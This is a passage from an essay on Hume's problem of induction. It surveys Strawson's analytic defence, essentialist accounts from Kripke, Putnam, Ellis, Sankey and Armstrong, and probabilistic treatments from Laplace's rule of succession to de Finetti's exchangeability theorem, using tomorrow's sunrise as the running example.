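These definitions are very useful because of regularities that physicists had already found, so their usefulness doesn't count against Locke's word "trifling". The 1983 resolution cites, among its reasons, "concordant determinations of the speed of light" by different laboratories. Had their results disagreed for reasons other than the krypton standard, defining the metre this way would have been foolish. The conference dropped the Earth's rotation as a standard because that regularity turned out to be less exact than others. So a definition can make a regularity official, but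 we need inductive grounds for expecting the definition to remain useful.

### Strawson: "reasonable" by definition

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, made the same move with the word "reasonable" instead of "day" or "swan" in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952). He argued that someone who has observed many F's in varied conditions, all of them G, has good evidence that all F's are G, because that is what we call good evidence. In a passage Henderson quotes, he calls it "an analytic proposition", true by the meanings of its words, that it is reasonable to believe things in proportion to the evidence for them. On this view, asking whether it is reasonable to rely on induction is like asking whether it is reasonable to be reasonable.

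He compared the question to one about the law. We can ask whether a particular act is legal and look for the answer in the law of the land. But we cannot ask whether the law of the land as a whole is legal, since there is no further law to test it by. In the same way, he thought, we can ask whether a particular inductive conclusion is justified, but there is no standard by which to judge induction in general.

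Strawson also considered someone who claims to have a better method, such as consulting an oracle. The only way to show that the oracle's method works is to point out that it has usually been right, which is an inductive argument. He concluded that the idea of a successful way of finding things out that has no inductive support is self-contradictory.

This is much better than redefining "swan", because Strawson kept the ordinary meaning of "reasonable". People already call a man reasonable for expecting the sunrise on evidence of this kind. Someone who said that a million sunrises gave no reason to expect another would be misusing the word "reason", or using it in some special philosophical sense.

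Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, replied in a 1957 article, *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* He argued that if beliefs are reasonable simply because we reach them inductively, we still have to show that reasonable beliefs are worth having. We approve of reasonable beliefs because we suppose that they are more likely to be true than guesses. Strawson's definition extends this approval to inductive beliefs without showing that they are more likely to be true. Salmon remarked sarcastically that such a justification only lets people who use inductive methods call themselves reasonable.

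Salmon's reply is the transfer objection again. Our ordinary word "reasonable" suggests both "reached by inductive methods" and "likely to be true". If we define it by the first alone, inductive beliefs are reasonable by definition, but Hume can ask whether reasonable beliefs are likely to be true. If we define it by both, reasonable beliefs are likely to be true by definition, but Hume can ask whether inductive beliefs are reasonable.

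A defender of Strawson could also argue that, in ordinary speech, calling a sunrise likely just means that the evidence favours it, which would make it true by definition that inductive conclusions are likely. But that leaves open whether likely things usually happen. Strawson accepted that some question of this sort remains. He distinguished the claim that induction is rational, which he thought true by definition, from the claim that it will go on being successful, which he called a "contingent, factual matter". Laurence BonJour, an American philosopher who defends knowledge independent of experience, objects that Hume's problem was about the second claim. This seems right. The newcomer who has watched the sun set wants to know whether it will come back, and people's approval of his expecting it doesn't answer that.

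The comparison with the law doesn't settle the question either. It makes no sense to ask whether a whole legal system is legal, but people often ask whether it is just, or whether they would be better off with another. Salmon adopted a distinction that Herbert Feigl, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, had drawn between two ways of justifying a rule. We *validate* a rule by deriving it from a more basic one, and we *vindicate* it by showing that following it serves some purpose. Strawson was right that nobody can validate the most basic rules of induction, but we can still ask whether they serve the purpose of predicting correctly, just as we can ask what a legal system is good for.

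Salmon hoped to answer that question along Reichenbach's lines, by arguing that induction will find the true frequencies if any method can. This is a weak defence of expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, because it concerns only the long run. So Salmon's criticism of Strawson is stronger than his own alternative.

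## Essentialism: laws hold because of what things are

Essentialists agree with Salmon's objection to Strawson that nobody can learn what the world will do from the meaning of a word. They believe that some regularities are necessary because of the nature of the things themselves, and not because of a definition, such as the European's definition of swans as white. They also think we have to discover this necessity by experiment. On their view, a chemist who finds out what gold consists of learns something that was not part of the meaning of "gold", and also learns that gold could not have consisted of anything else.

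For a long time this combination looked impossible. Hume and Ayer both assumed that any truth we need observation to know could have been false. In the early 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that how we come to know a truth and whether it could have been false are separate matters.

### Kripke on identity and names

The argument in Kripke (1980), *Naming and Necessity*, starts from identity:

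1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself.
2. If *a* and *b* are one and the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.
3. It is true of *a* that it is necessarily identical with *a*.
4. So if *a* and *b* are one and the same thing, *b* is necessarily identical with *a*.

Essentialism is a claim about things, and to get a necessarily true sentence from it, we need words that refer to the same thing in every situation we describe. "The first Postmaster General of the United States" refers to Benjamin Franklin, but it would have referred to someone else if that person had got the job. The name "Franklin" refers to Franklin even when we describe a situation in which he remained a printer all his life. Kripke calls a word like "Franklin" a rigid designator. When two rigid designators refer to the same thing, a sentence that equates them is necessarily true, even if it took research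 to discover its truth. The Greeks called a bright planet in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, and only observation could show that both were Venus. But since both names refer to Venus, there is no possible situation in which Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets.

Kripke thinks that words like "gold" and "water" also work this way. Locke had said that we call something gold if it fits our idea of a heavy yellow metal. Kripke asks us to suppose that gold is really blue and looks yellow only because of an optical illusion. We would say that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. Iron pyrites ("fool's gold") looks like gold but isn't. If the mountains that now contain gold had contained pyrites instead, there would have been no gold in them, even if the local people had called the pyrites "gold". Gold is the element with atomic number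 79, so on Kripke's view nothing without that atomic number could be gold.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, reached the same conclusion with a science-fiction story. Twin Earth is exactly like our planet except that its lakes and taps contain a compound Putnam calls XYZ instead of H₂O. In ordinary conditions, nobody can distinguish XYZ from water. In 1750, before chemists could have detected the difference, an English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had all the same thoughts about what they called "water", but Putnam argues that they were talking about different liquids. Visitors from Earth would at first report that Twin Earth has water, then correct themselves after analysing it.

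Putnam argues that a person who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as this. Scientists may take a long time to find out which other samples are the same liquid. Once they know that the stuff in the glass is H₂O, a story about lakes of XYZ describes a world with something else in its lakes, not a world in which water is XYZ. We can still imagine experiences that would convince us that water isn't H₂O. Putnam writes of that supposition, "It is conceivable but it isn't possible!"

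Kripke says little about how a general word like "water" can be rigid. University of Notre Dame's *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), a handout for a seminar, suggests a way to fill the gap, which we can set out in four steps:

1. We use "water" for whatever belongs to the same chemical kind as the stuff in our rivers.
2. Each chemical kind has its own composition, and nothing belongs to two of them.
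3. The stuff in our rivers is H₂O.
4. So in every possible situation, whatever is water is H₂O.

### Is this only a choice of words?

The first step is about how we use a word, while the third is a discovery. The philosopher Alan Sidelle argued in 1989 that all the necessity comes from our conventions and that chemistry only fills in the details. He has a point, because we could have used "water" for any clear, drinkable liquid, and XYZ would then have been water too.

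Yet a choice of words could not have changed what chemists found in the rivers. On Putnam's account, if the king of Siam meant by "water" the stuff in his own rivers, he could not have made water liquid by definition. Chemists would then have to determine whether the hard stuff on Dutch canals was the same substance, and the king was wrong about it.

A substance's composition also determines properties that are not part of its definition, so a chemist who knows the composition can make the kind of prediction that Poincaré wanted from the law about phosphorus.

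Philosophers still disagree about Putnam's conclusion about Twin Earth. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a recent paper, argues that Putnam meant to consider only cases that the laws of nature allow, and that his conclusion is unwarranted if we hold him to that. Putnam himself wrote in 1990 that it made no sense to ask what would count as water in every possible world, though he still thought that scientists discover what water is. His doubt was about worlds with different laws. Essentialists reply that water could not exist in a world whose laws would make it behave differently.

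### Ellis: what things do is part of what they are

To say anything about sunrises, essentialists need claims about what things do as well as what they consist of. Ellis (1998), in *An Essentialist Perspective on the Problem of Induction*, holds that the basic kinds of things have their dispositions essentially, and that laws describe those dispositions. He calls this scientific essentialism and contrasts it with the view that matter is passive, which Hume shared with Descartes, Locke, Newton and Kant. On that view, things have no powers of their own and the laws of nature move them, so the same things could have behaved quite differently under other laws.

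An electron repels other electrons because of its negative charge, and having that charge is part of being an electron. So anything that did not repel electrons would not be an electron, and electrons repel one another in every possible world that contains them. Ellis's *Scientific Essentialism* (2007, first published in 2001) defends the claim that the fundamental laws depend on the essential properties of things. As Beebee (2011) explains in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, Ellis means that worlds with the same kinds of things have the same laws. Other worlds can have different laws, since a world without electrons need not have laws about them.

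In 1932 the physicist Carl Anderson photographed the track of a particle that seemed as light as an electron but curved the opposite way in a magnetic field, as a positively charged particle would. Such a particle attracts electrons. Anderson called his paper *The Positive Electron*, and physicists could have kept that name instead of choosing "positron". Under either name, the particle is different in kind from an electron, because an electron and a positron can destroy each other when they meet, and two electrons cannot.

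Ellis gives laws a general form. Let P be a disposition, C the circumstances that trigger it, and E the effect. Necessarily, anything that has P and is in C displays E. If a thing has P essentially, then necessarily, if it is in C, it displays E. Ellis points out that this is the sort of necessary connection between events that Hume rejected. He assumes for simplicity that the effect always follows, but he thinks most laws give only probabilities. An atom of uranium-238, for example, has an even chance of decaying within about 4.5 billion years, and on his view it has this chance by nature.

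Ellis is strict about what counts as a natural kind. The boundaries between kinds must exist whatever we think about them, and members of the most specific kinds must be exactly alike in their internal make-up. Chemical compounds pass this test. Animal species don't, because their members differ genetically and each species shades into its ancestors, so he calls them "cluster kinds". Black swans are therefore no problem for his view, which doesn't require all swans to be alike.

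On this view, if we have good reason to think that some samples belong to a natural kind and that a property is essential to that kind, we can immediately infer that every member has it. The hard part is explaining why an inductive inference sometimes fails. The sample may not belong to the kind, the trigger may not have worked, something may have masked the effect, or we may have been wrong about what is essential.

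Lord Rayleigh faced such a failure in the early 1890s, when he found that nitrogen taken from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemical compounds. Chemists still assumed that nitrogen has a fixed density, so they looked for an impurity or an unusual form of nitrogen. In 1894 Rayleigh and William Ramsay found that the gas from the air contained another element, argon. According to a University of St Andrews handout (2016) on a later book by Ellis, he claims that essentialism replaces the Humean's "irresolvable sceptical doubts" with doubts of this kind, which scientists know how to handle.

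### What Hume was imagining

To show that nature could change, Hume asked us to conceive of a substance that looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. An essentialist can grant that we conceive of this clearly, and even that such a substance could exist. But snow is frozen water, and Hume's substance would not be, so he mistook a different substance for snow behaving differently.

Kripke explains why people naturally make the mistake of saying that gold might have turned out to be a compound. The University of Notre Dame handout quotes his correction, roughly that there could have been a compound with all the properties people first knew gold to have. We imagine this real possibility but describe it wrongly.

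Ellis had once accepted Hume's step. In 1965 he defended ordinary induction on practical grounds. Someone who predicts that emeralds are grue, so that those first examined after a certain date will be blue, has to give up most of what we know about light and matter. Ellis thought it irrational to give this up because of one's own prediction rather than anything that had happened. But he worried that someone might work out a complete rival physics in which emeralds are grue, and that we would then have no reason to prefer ours.

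Ellis later decided that there could be no grue physics. The date on which someone first examines a stone depends on how that event relates to others, such as the one from which we count the years, and this relation can't be part of what an emerald is. So a law that follows from the nature of emeralds cannot mention a date. This answer is more direct than his earlier one because it rules out grue physics itself as well as the decision to believe in it. He still says only that essentialism changes the problem of induction and may not solve it.

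### Sankey: kinds make nature uniform

Hume could reply that we know what things are only from the cases we have observed. Howard Sankey takes up this challenge. Sankey (1997), in *Induction and Natural Kinds*, starts from the work of Hilary Kornblith, who took it for granted that induction succeeds in science and asked why. Kornblith's answer was that nature contains kinds whose properties come in stable groups, and that evolution has given us minds that pick out these kinds. (W. V. Quine had made a similar point in 1969, when he wrote that creatures which are always wrong in their inductions have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce.) Sankey wanted to answer the sceptic as well. His argument has six steps:

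1. Scientists have made many accurate predictions by induction.
2. The best explanation is that there are natural kinds, whose members all share certain essential properties.
3. So there are natural kinds.
4. Every member of a kind has its essential properties, including the members nobody has observed.
5. So when we infer that unobserved members will have a property of this sort, we are right.
6. So induction about natural kinds is reliable, and we are justified in using it.

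The fourth step is a narrow version of the uniformity principle. Sankey claims only that the members of a kind share their essential properties, not that the future generally resembles the past.

*Ontological Solutions to the Problem of Induction* (Hatef, 2022) illustrates the argument with iron. Every sample with atomic number 26 that people have melted has melted at 1,536 °C. If having that atomic number makes something iron, and melting at that temperature is essential to iron, then the next sample with atomic number 26 will also melt at 1,536 °C. Unlike the definition of F*, this gives a real prediction, because we can find out a sample's atomic number without melting it.

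Sankey suggests that good inductions mostly concern essential properties and bad ones accidental properties, but he also allows for properties that depend on essential ones. Although ravens are not essentially black, Sankey (2021), in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, says that their colour depends on their genes, so we can expect the next raven to be black. (He counts species as natural kinds, though Ellis doesn't.) Cars are not a natural kind, but stepping in front of one tomorrow will be dangerous because a car, like a charging buffalo, is a large mass moving fast.

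The second step of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. Like induction, it goes beyond the evidence, so Sankey seems to be using one doubtful kind of inference to justify another. In 1997 he replied that he was at least not using simple induction, which goes from observed cases to all cases, to justify itself. After Stathis Psillos renewed the charge of circularity, Sankey gave a bolder answer in 2021. He says we use inference to the best explanation to find out that there are natural kinds, but the kinds make induction reliable, and would do so even if nobody had ever thought of the argument. Similarly, a thermometer works because mercury expands steadily as it gets hotter, whether or not the nurse using it has seen this proved.

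The answer depends on reliabilism, the view that a method justifies our beliefs if it in fact tends to produce true ones. Van Cleve relied on the same view to defend rule-circular arguments. A critic may insist that we are justified in using induction only if we have good reason to believe it reliable. Sankey compares this demand to the claim that we must know that we know something in order to know it. He sees no need to accept the demand, but admits that anyone who does will reject his whole approach.

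### Armstrong: laws as relations between universals

Hatef points out that natural kinds help the inference only through the claim that whatever is F must be G. So we might infer this claim directly, without the kinds. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had done something like this in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983).

Armstrong believed in universals, features that many things literally share. The charge of an electron, for example, is one thing present in every electron. He held that a law is a relation between two universals, which he wrote as N(F,G), meaning that being F necessitates being G. If N(F,G) holds, every F is G, but every F could be G without it. All four tosses of the melted coin in the first section landed heads, though nothing about being a toss of that coin required it.

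Unlike Ellis, Armstrong thought that the laws of nature are contingent, so the universals F and G might not have been related in this way. He agreed with Hume about this, but denied that laws are mere regularities.

His justification of induction has two steps:

1. All observed F's have been G. The best explanation is that N(F,G) holds, so we infer that it does.
2. If N(F,G) holds, then all F's are G, so the unobserved F's are G too.

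The second step is deduction, but the first uses inference to the best explanation, which seminar notes from NYU describe as treating how well an explanation would satisfy us, if we knew it to be true, as a guide to whether it is true. Armstrong argued that people who think laws are only regularities cannot take the first step. For them, "All F's are G" amounts to "the observed F's are G, and so are the unobserved ones". The first half is the fact we want to explain, and the second half does not help explain it.

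Suppose a hotel guest has seen three bedrooms, all of them blue, and asks why. If the porter says that the owner ordered the decorators to use only blue paint, he has explained the three rooms, and the guest can work out the colour of the fourth. If he says instead that every room in the hotel is blue, he has only added more rooms to explain.

Hatef replies that if an explanation only has to entail the fact to be explained, the bare regularity is enough. But that standard is too weak, because "the three rooms are blue and Paris is in France" also entails that the three rooms are blue. Armstrong's point about explanation seems right, though it applies only to the most basic regularities. As Beebee says, we can explain why emus don't fly by citing the size of their wings, without any special relation between being an emu and staying on the ground.

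| Why are all F's G? | Could an F have failed to be G? | How do we know? |
|---|---|---|
| We apply the word "F" only to things that are G (definition) | No, because we would not have called it F | By knowing the language |
| F's are G by nature (Ellis, Sankey) | No, because it would have been another kind of thing | By investigating what F's are |
| Being F necessitates being G (Armstrong) | Yes, if the laws had been different | By inferring a law as the best explanation |
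| They just are (the regularity view) | Yes | By observing F's and generalizing |

### Which parts of the sunrise are necessary

Neither Ellis nor Armstrong needs to count "the sun rises every day" as a law. They can claim necessity for the laws behind the sunrise, but not for the arrangement of the Earth and the sun.

The sun shines because protons, the nuclei of hydrogen, fuse into helium in its core at about 15 million °C. For Ellis, protons would by nature be disposed to fuse in these conditions, with a certain probability. The probability is so low that a proton takes about nine billion years on average to fuse, which is why the sun has lasted so long. Something that had no tendency to fuse in the same conditions might look like hydrogen but would not be hydrogen. Armstrong would say there could have been hydrogen that never fused, but that our hydrogen has to obey our laws.

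If the sun's fusion stopped tonight, its stored heat would keep it shining for millions of years. Tomorrow's light therefore depends more directly on the disposition of hot matter to glow than on fusion.

Sankey lists gravitational attraction among the natural kinds of relation that Ellis recognizes, so it would be no accident that the sun holds the Earth in its orbit. Ellis also holds that every process in a world like ours conserves certain quantities. If angular momentum is one of them, a spinning planet has to keep its spin unless something acts on it.

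But nothing in the nature of rock, iron or water makes a planet spin once a day. The Moon, for example, always keeps the same face towards us. If the Earth had always kept one face towards the sun, it would have been made of the same materials, with the same dispositions, but nobody on it would ever have seen a sunrise.

The essence of this particular planet does not seem to make its rate of spin necessary. Kripke thought that individual things have some properties essentially. A particular wooden table, for example, could not have been made from ice. By the same reasoning, perhaps the Earth could not have formed from entirely different matter. But the same matter could have come together with more or less spin, and later collisions could have changed that spin.

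Essentialists can claim that a conditional is necessary: if the Earth is turning as it is now, the sun is as it is now, and nothing interferes, the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume's sunless morning is therefore still possible, even for Ellis, if something stops the Earth turning or blocks the light. Ellis could rule out only a sunless morning on which all the same things, in the same arrangement, behaved differently.

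This makes the sunrise an awkward case for Sankey, who said that inductions about accidental properties tend to fail. The Earth's rotation is accidental, yet few inductions are better than the one about tomorrow's sunrise. He could answer that conservation is essential, so we can infer from the observed rotation that it will continue. That would account for an astronomer's prediction, but most people have expected the sunrise without knowing that the Earth turns. In 2021 Sankey discussed a similar case, a potted plant that has always thrived after watering. Its owner can expect it to thrive again without thinking about what kind of plant it is. Sankey now accepts that there are good inductions about single things like this, and says we still need to explain why they are reliable when natural kinds play no apparent part.

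## Are days like draws from an urn?

People who do not know that the Earth turns have little evidence about tomorrow's sunrise except the record of past ones. Laplace's rule seems to suit them because its only input is a count, but it also assumes that mornings are like draws from an urn whose contents are unknown and never change.

Zabell tentatively traces this comparison to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713). Bernoulli wanted to apply the mathematics of dice to weather, disease and human skill, so he treated the changes in the air and the diseases of the body as separate cases, like the faces of a die, though he admitted that nobody could count them. By the 1870s Jevons wrote that nature is to us "like an infinite ballot-box". Others rejected the comparison. The English mathematician Edward Waring asked in 1794 who could determine when the sun would probably stop running its present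 course, and the French philosopher Auguste Comte called Laplace's work a "philosophical aberration".

### Condorcet and his critics

Condorcet held that our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow differs only in degree from our belief that we won't draw the one black ball among ten million white ones. Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who published a probability textbook in 1889, replied that the two beliefs differ in kind. The chance of drawing the black ball is one in ten million, and anyone who gives another figure is wrong, but the chance of a sunrise varies from one mind to another. Bertrand wrote that a philosopher misled by a false science might announce that the sun will soon go out, and would be as much within his rights as Condorcet.

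Bertrand is right about Condorcet's urn, because we know what is in it. Nobody knows the proportions in Laplace's urn, so two people who start with different guesses about them can give different odds on the next ball, even if both have counted the earlier draws correctly. Odds on an urn can therefore depend on opinion just as odds on the sunrise do, and Condorcet would have done better to choose an urn with unknown contents.

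Much earlier, in their 1799 *Mémoire sur l'art d'estimer la probabilité des causes par les effets*, Prevost and L'Huilier had objected that the expectation of a sunrise comes from instinct. They also complained that Condorcet had traced our judgments of distance by eye, and even our belief that physical objects exist, to the same motive as our expectations about the urn.

A companion paper, *Remarques sur l'utilité & l'étendue du principe*, makes a more serious objection. Laplace's method first estimates which cause probably produced the past events, then supposes that the same cause will act next time. The paper points out that this assumes the laws of nature are constant, and that the calculation cannot show how far to trust that assumption. Even the craftsman who makes a fair die relies on how earlier dice have behaved. The paper attributes our trust in nature's constancy to an "instinct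 of belief", which is very close to what Hume called custom.

In his *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités*, from the same period as his remark about the sunrise, Condorcet explained that the usual formula is exact only if the chance stays the same or varies at random around a fixed average, as it would if someone filled many urns by drawing blindly from one large urn. With natural events, he thought, the order might matter too. Suppose that an event has happened in 51,000 trials out of 100,000, but that it happened much more often than not at the start, about half the time in the middle, and less than half the time towards the end. The formula uses only the totals, so it predicts that the event will keep happening slightly more than half the time, whereas the trend suggests that it will happen less than half the time.

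Condorcet then worked out the probability of a third success after two in a row without assuming a constant chance. The usual formula, which does assume one, gives 3/4. If each event may have its own chance, regardless of order, the answer is 3/5. If the chance may also depend on the event's place in the series, it is 25/42, or just under 0.6. Condorcet recommended the last method unless we have some reason to make a stronger assumption. But he added that the constancy we have found in a great many kinds of natural event supports constancy in a new kind. One careful observation of a natural fact can therefore make it very probable that the fact is constant. Price thought the same about people who already know that nature is regular.

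### Old men and false alarms

The rule of succession gives absurd results when the chance changes from one trial to the next. If we apply it to years of life, it implies that a child of five is about thirteen times as likely as a man of 90 to die within the year.

Venn ridiculed the rule with three examples of something happening three times: rain on successive days, hens dying after a dose of strychnine, and people coming to help after a false alarm of fire. The rule gives a probability of 4/5 that each will happen a fourth time. This may be reasonable for the rain, but it is far too low for the strychnine, because we know what poison does, and too high for the false alarm, because people who have come three times for nothing are less likely to come again.

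The rule is a poor fit for the man of 90 because ageing changes his chance of surviving, and for the false alarms because each trial affects the next. The sun ages too, but too slowly to matter for tomorrow, and no one supposes that one sunrise affects the next. So the rule fits sunrises better than it fits Venn's examples, although we know this only because we know something about the sun.

### Equal ignorance, described in two ways

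Laplace's calculation also relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nothing we know favours one of them. Jevons defended the principle with the proposition "a platythliptic coefficient is positive", which he gave a probability of 1/2 because we have no idea what "platythliptic" means. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked in reply whether a person who knows no Arabic should give even odds to every statement in Arabic. Zabell adds that we can't be completely ignorant about a proposition we understand, since understanding its words already takes some knowledge.

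Worse, the principle can contradict itself. Suppose a train takes between one and two hours to travel 60 miles, and we know nothing else about it. If every journey time in that range is equally likely, the probability that the train takes more than an hour and a half is 1/2. But we also know that its average speed is between 30 and 60 miles per hour. A train that takes more than an hour and a half averages less than 40, so if every speed is equally likely, the probability is only 1/3. We know as little about the speed as about the time, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

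Bertrand avoided such contradictions by using equal chances only when he could count the cases, as with dice. According to Bru, in *Les leçons de calcul des probabilités de Joseph Bertrand*, he thought that nobody could say in advance how a point would be chosen by chance from a continuous range, and that one should then rely on statistics. On Bertrand's view, Laplace was not justified in treating every value of the sun's chance as equally likely. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries allowed equal probabilities only when we know something about the alternatives and our knowledge is evenly balanced between them, as it is for the faces of a well-made die. Zabell goes further and says that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so, and that we cannot get this judgment from a rule.

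Some researchers still hope for such a rule. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend replacing indifference with a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and they measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. This prior still depends partly on how hypotheses are described, because a program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another.

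### Days or years

Laplace's sunrise calculation has the same fault as the train example, because we can count either days or years. Call a year unbroken if the sun rises on every day of it. Before the first sunrise, a person who counts years gives the first year a 1/2 probability of being unbroken. A person who counts days needs 365 successes in a row, and Laplace's formula for a run of *n* successes, 1/(*n* + 1), gives 1/366. Both started out equally ignorant and applied the rule correctly.

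The second figure is so low because treating every daily chance as equally likely is a strong assumption about whole years. Even with a daily chance of 0.9, the probability of an unbroken year is only about 2 in 100 million billion. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the daily chances is therefore almost certain that the first year will contain a failure.

| Unbroken years so far | Chance of a failure next year, counting years | Chance of a failure next year, counting days |
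|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 365/366 |
| 1 | 1/3 | about 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/12 | about 1/11 |
| 100 | 1/102 | about 1/101 |
| 5,000 | 1/5,002 | about 1/5,001 |

After 5,000 years the choice of unit hardly matters, but after one year it matters a good deal. Assuming 365-day years, the two people would agree exactly if the one who counts days began as though he had already seen 364 sunrises. So choosing a longer unit has the same effect as starting out with more confidence. This matters little for the sunrise, which has a long record, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the rule on a new phenomenon with a short record.

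### Does the order matter?

The English logician W. E. Johnson found a way to say what days must be like without mentioning an urn. In 1924 he proposed a "permutation postulate", which says that a given number of successes and failures is equally probable in any order. This is exchangeability, the property that Laplace's assumptions give to sunrises. By the rule of succession, for example, the probability that the sun rises, then fails, then rises twice is

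1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20,

and the probability that it rises three times and then fails is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

Exchangeable events need not be independent. Prevost and L'Huilier compared two dice, one that we know has aces on half its faces and one whose faces we know nothing about. The probability of an ace on the first throw is 1/2 for both. The probability of two aces in a row is 1/4 for the known die but 1/3 for the unknown one, because a first ace makes it more likely that the unknown die has many. For four aces in a row, the probabilities are 1/16 and 1/5. The order of results doesn't matter for either die, but we can learn from experience only about the unknown one.

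*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who developed the idea of exchangeability most fully, took it to express what a person knows rather than a physical property. So we can ask whether we have any information that makes the order of days matter, instead of whether days are really like draws from an urn.

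For sunrises, we do. Zabell points out that it is very improbable that the sun will rise tomorrow and fail the day after, but far more improbable that it will fail tomorrow and rise the day after. Anything powerful enough to prevent a sunrise would probably prevent the next one too. (Norton would say that this is a fact about the Earth, and that such facts have to license any use of the rule.)

Yet Laplace's figure can survive this. Suppose that each morning there is a fixed but unknown chance that the sun stops for good, and that we treat every value of this chance as equally likely. The order of outcomes now matters, since no sunrise can follow a failure. But the probability of *n* sunrises in a row is still 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability of another is still (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), because our record contains no failures and what would happen after one makes no difference. Laplace's figure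 requires only that the chance of a *first* failure stay the same from one morning to the next.

### How quickly to learn

Exchangeability alone does not determine the probability of a sunrise. In 1924 Johnson also assumed that every proportion of outcomes is equally likely, which extends the uniform prior to any number of alternatives. If we distinguish clear sunrises, cloudy sunrises and no sunrise, his assumption makes the chance of no sunrise on the first morning 1/3 instead of 1/2, although we have only split sunrise into two alternatives.

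Johnson later replaced this assumption with a weaker one. He supposed that the probability of an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of trials, so that it doesn't matter how the remaining trials divide among the other outcomes. From this he derived a whole family of rules. For two alternatives, after *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of another success is

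(*s* + *k*)/(*n* + 2*k*),

where *k* can be any positive number. We can think of *k* as the number of imaginary successes, and also of imaginary failures, that a person adds to the record before starting. Laplace's rule sets *k* at 1. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap arrived at the same family in 1952 and called it a continuum of inductive methods.

The larger a person's *k*, the longer the record must be before they move far from even odds. If *k* is small, a very short record is enough.

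| *k* | Chance of another sunrise after one | After ten | Chance of *no* sunrise tomorrow, after Laplace's 1,826,213 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.999 | about 5.5 in a billion |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.917 | about 5.5 in ten million |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.524 | about 5.5 in 100,000 |

All three people in the last column are practically certain that the sun will rise, so they agree for everyday purposes. But the most cautious of them thinks a failure is 10,000 times as likely as the most trusting one does. More sunrises will hardly change that ratio, because each one lowers all three probabilities of failure in nearly the same proportion. To break even on insurance that paid £1 billion if the sun failed to rise tomorrow, they would have to charge about £5.50, £550 and £55,000. So the famous 1,826,214 to 1 depends on the choice of *k* as much as on the sunrises, and neither Johnson's assumptions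 nor the laws of probability determine *k*.

### De Finetti's theorem

In 1931 de Finetti proved a result that does not require a choice of *k*. Suppose a person judges an endless series of events exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. Her probabilities are then exactly what they would be if she thought someone had picked an urn at random from a collection and was drawing balls from it, putting each one back. The theorem assumes only her judgment about order, and not that nature is an urn, which Comte and others had denied.

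As the record grows, she will therefore come to expect future events to occur about as often as past ones have. This is true for many different priors, so people who start out disagreeing will converge on the observed frequency.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) says that this happens "under mild conditions", but some beliefs don't meet them. A person who is certain that a coin is fair judges its tosses exchangeable and learns nothing from them, even after a thousand heads. A person who rules out every chance of sunrise above 0.9 will never be more than 90 per cent confident of one. The theorem also doesn't limit how long this takes. Someone whose *k* is a trillion satisfies all the conditions, but after 5,000 years of sunrises would still give almost even odds on the next one.

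Being certain that events are exchangeable can prevent learning. In Condorcet's example, an event becomes steadily rarer, but a person who is sure that the order is irrelevant will look only at the totals and miss the trend. To notice it, she must already have given some probability to the order mattering.

### Is this an answer to Hume?

Zabell writes that with de Finetti's theorem "one of the deep problems of philosophy has yielded to direct attack". In his view, the theorem explains induction as a matter of consistency. If we judge past and future exchangeable, we must expect future frequencies to resemble past ones, or our beliefs will conflict with one another. He says a critic must therefore either question whether we can express beliefs as probabilities and revise them in this way, or complain that Hume's problem is badly posed, since Hume never said in what respect the future should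 resemble the past.

But a critic can also question the assumption that past and future days are exchangeable. Imagine a man who thinks of all the days up to tonight as draws from one urn, and of all later days as draws from another urn, filled separately. He considers the order irrelevant within each group, but he won't exchange a past day for a future one. He learns a great deal about the first urn from the record and nothing about the second, so he gives tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 1/2. His beliefs pass de Finetti's test of consistency, because no bookmaker could use the man's odds to sell him a set of bets that would lose him money whatever happened. De Finetti's theorem gives him no reason to change his mind, so it doesn't meet Hume's demand for one.

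Goodman's emeralds raise a related difficulty. Suppose a day "conforms" if it comes before midnight tonight and has a sunrise, or comes later and has none. Every day so far has conformed. If someone judges the order of conforming and non-conforming days irrelevant, the theorem will lead her, given a suitable prior, to be almost certain that tomorrow will conform, which means the sun won't rise. The theorem applies equally well to both descriptions, so it can't be the reason to prefer "the sun rises".

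Zabell could fairly reply that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the uniformity principle. Someone certain that a coin is fair judges its tosses exchangeable but does not expect the next ten to resemble the last ten. De Finetti therefore derived the expectation of uniformity without assuming it. Nearly everyone judges many things exchangeable, and anyone who does so with a prior that leaves room for learning cannot consistently refuse to learn from experience. Hume did not think reasoning could establish this much.

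Exchangeability is still an assumption about how the future relates to the past. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) describes it as Hume's principle restated as a symmetry between past and future. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026), which takes de Finetti's side, calls it "a further assumption" on top of consistency, and values the theorem for making that assumption visible. Prevost and L'Huilier had already said in the 1790s that the calculation assumes nature is constant. De Finetti stated exactly what the calculation has to assume and proved what follows from it.

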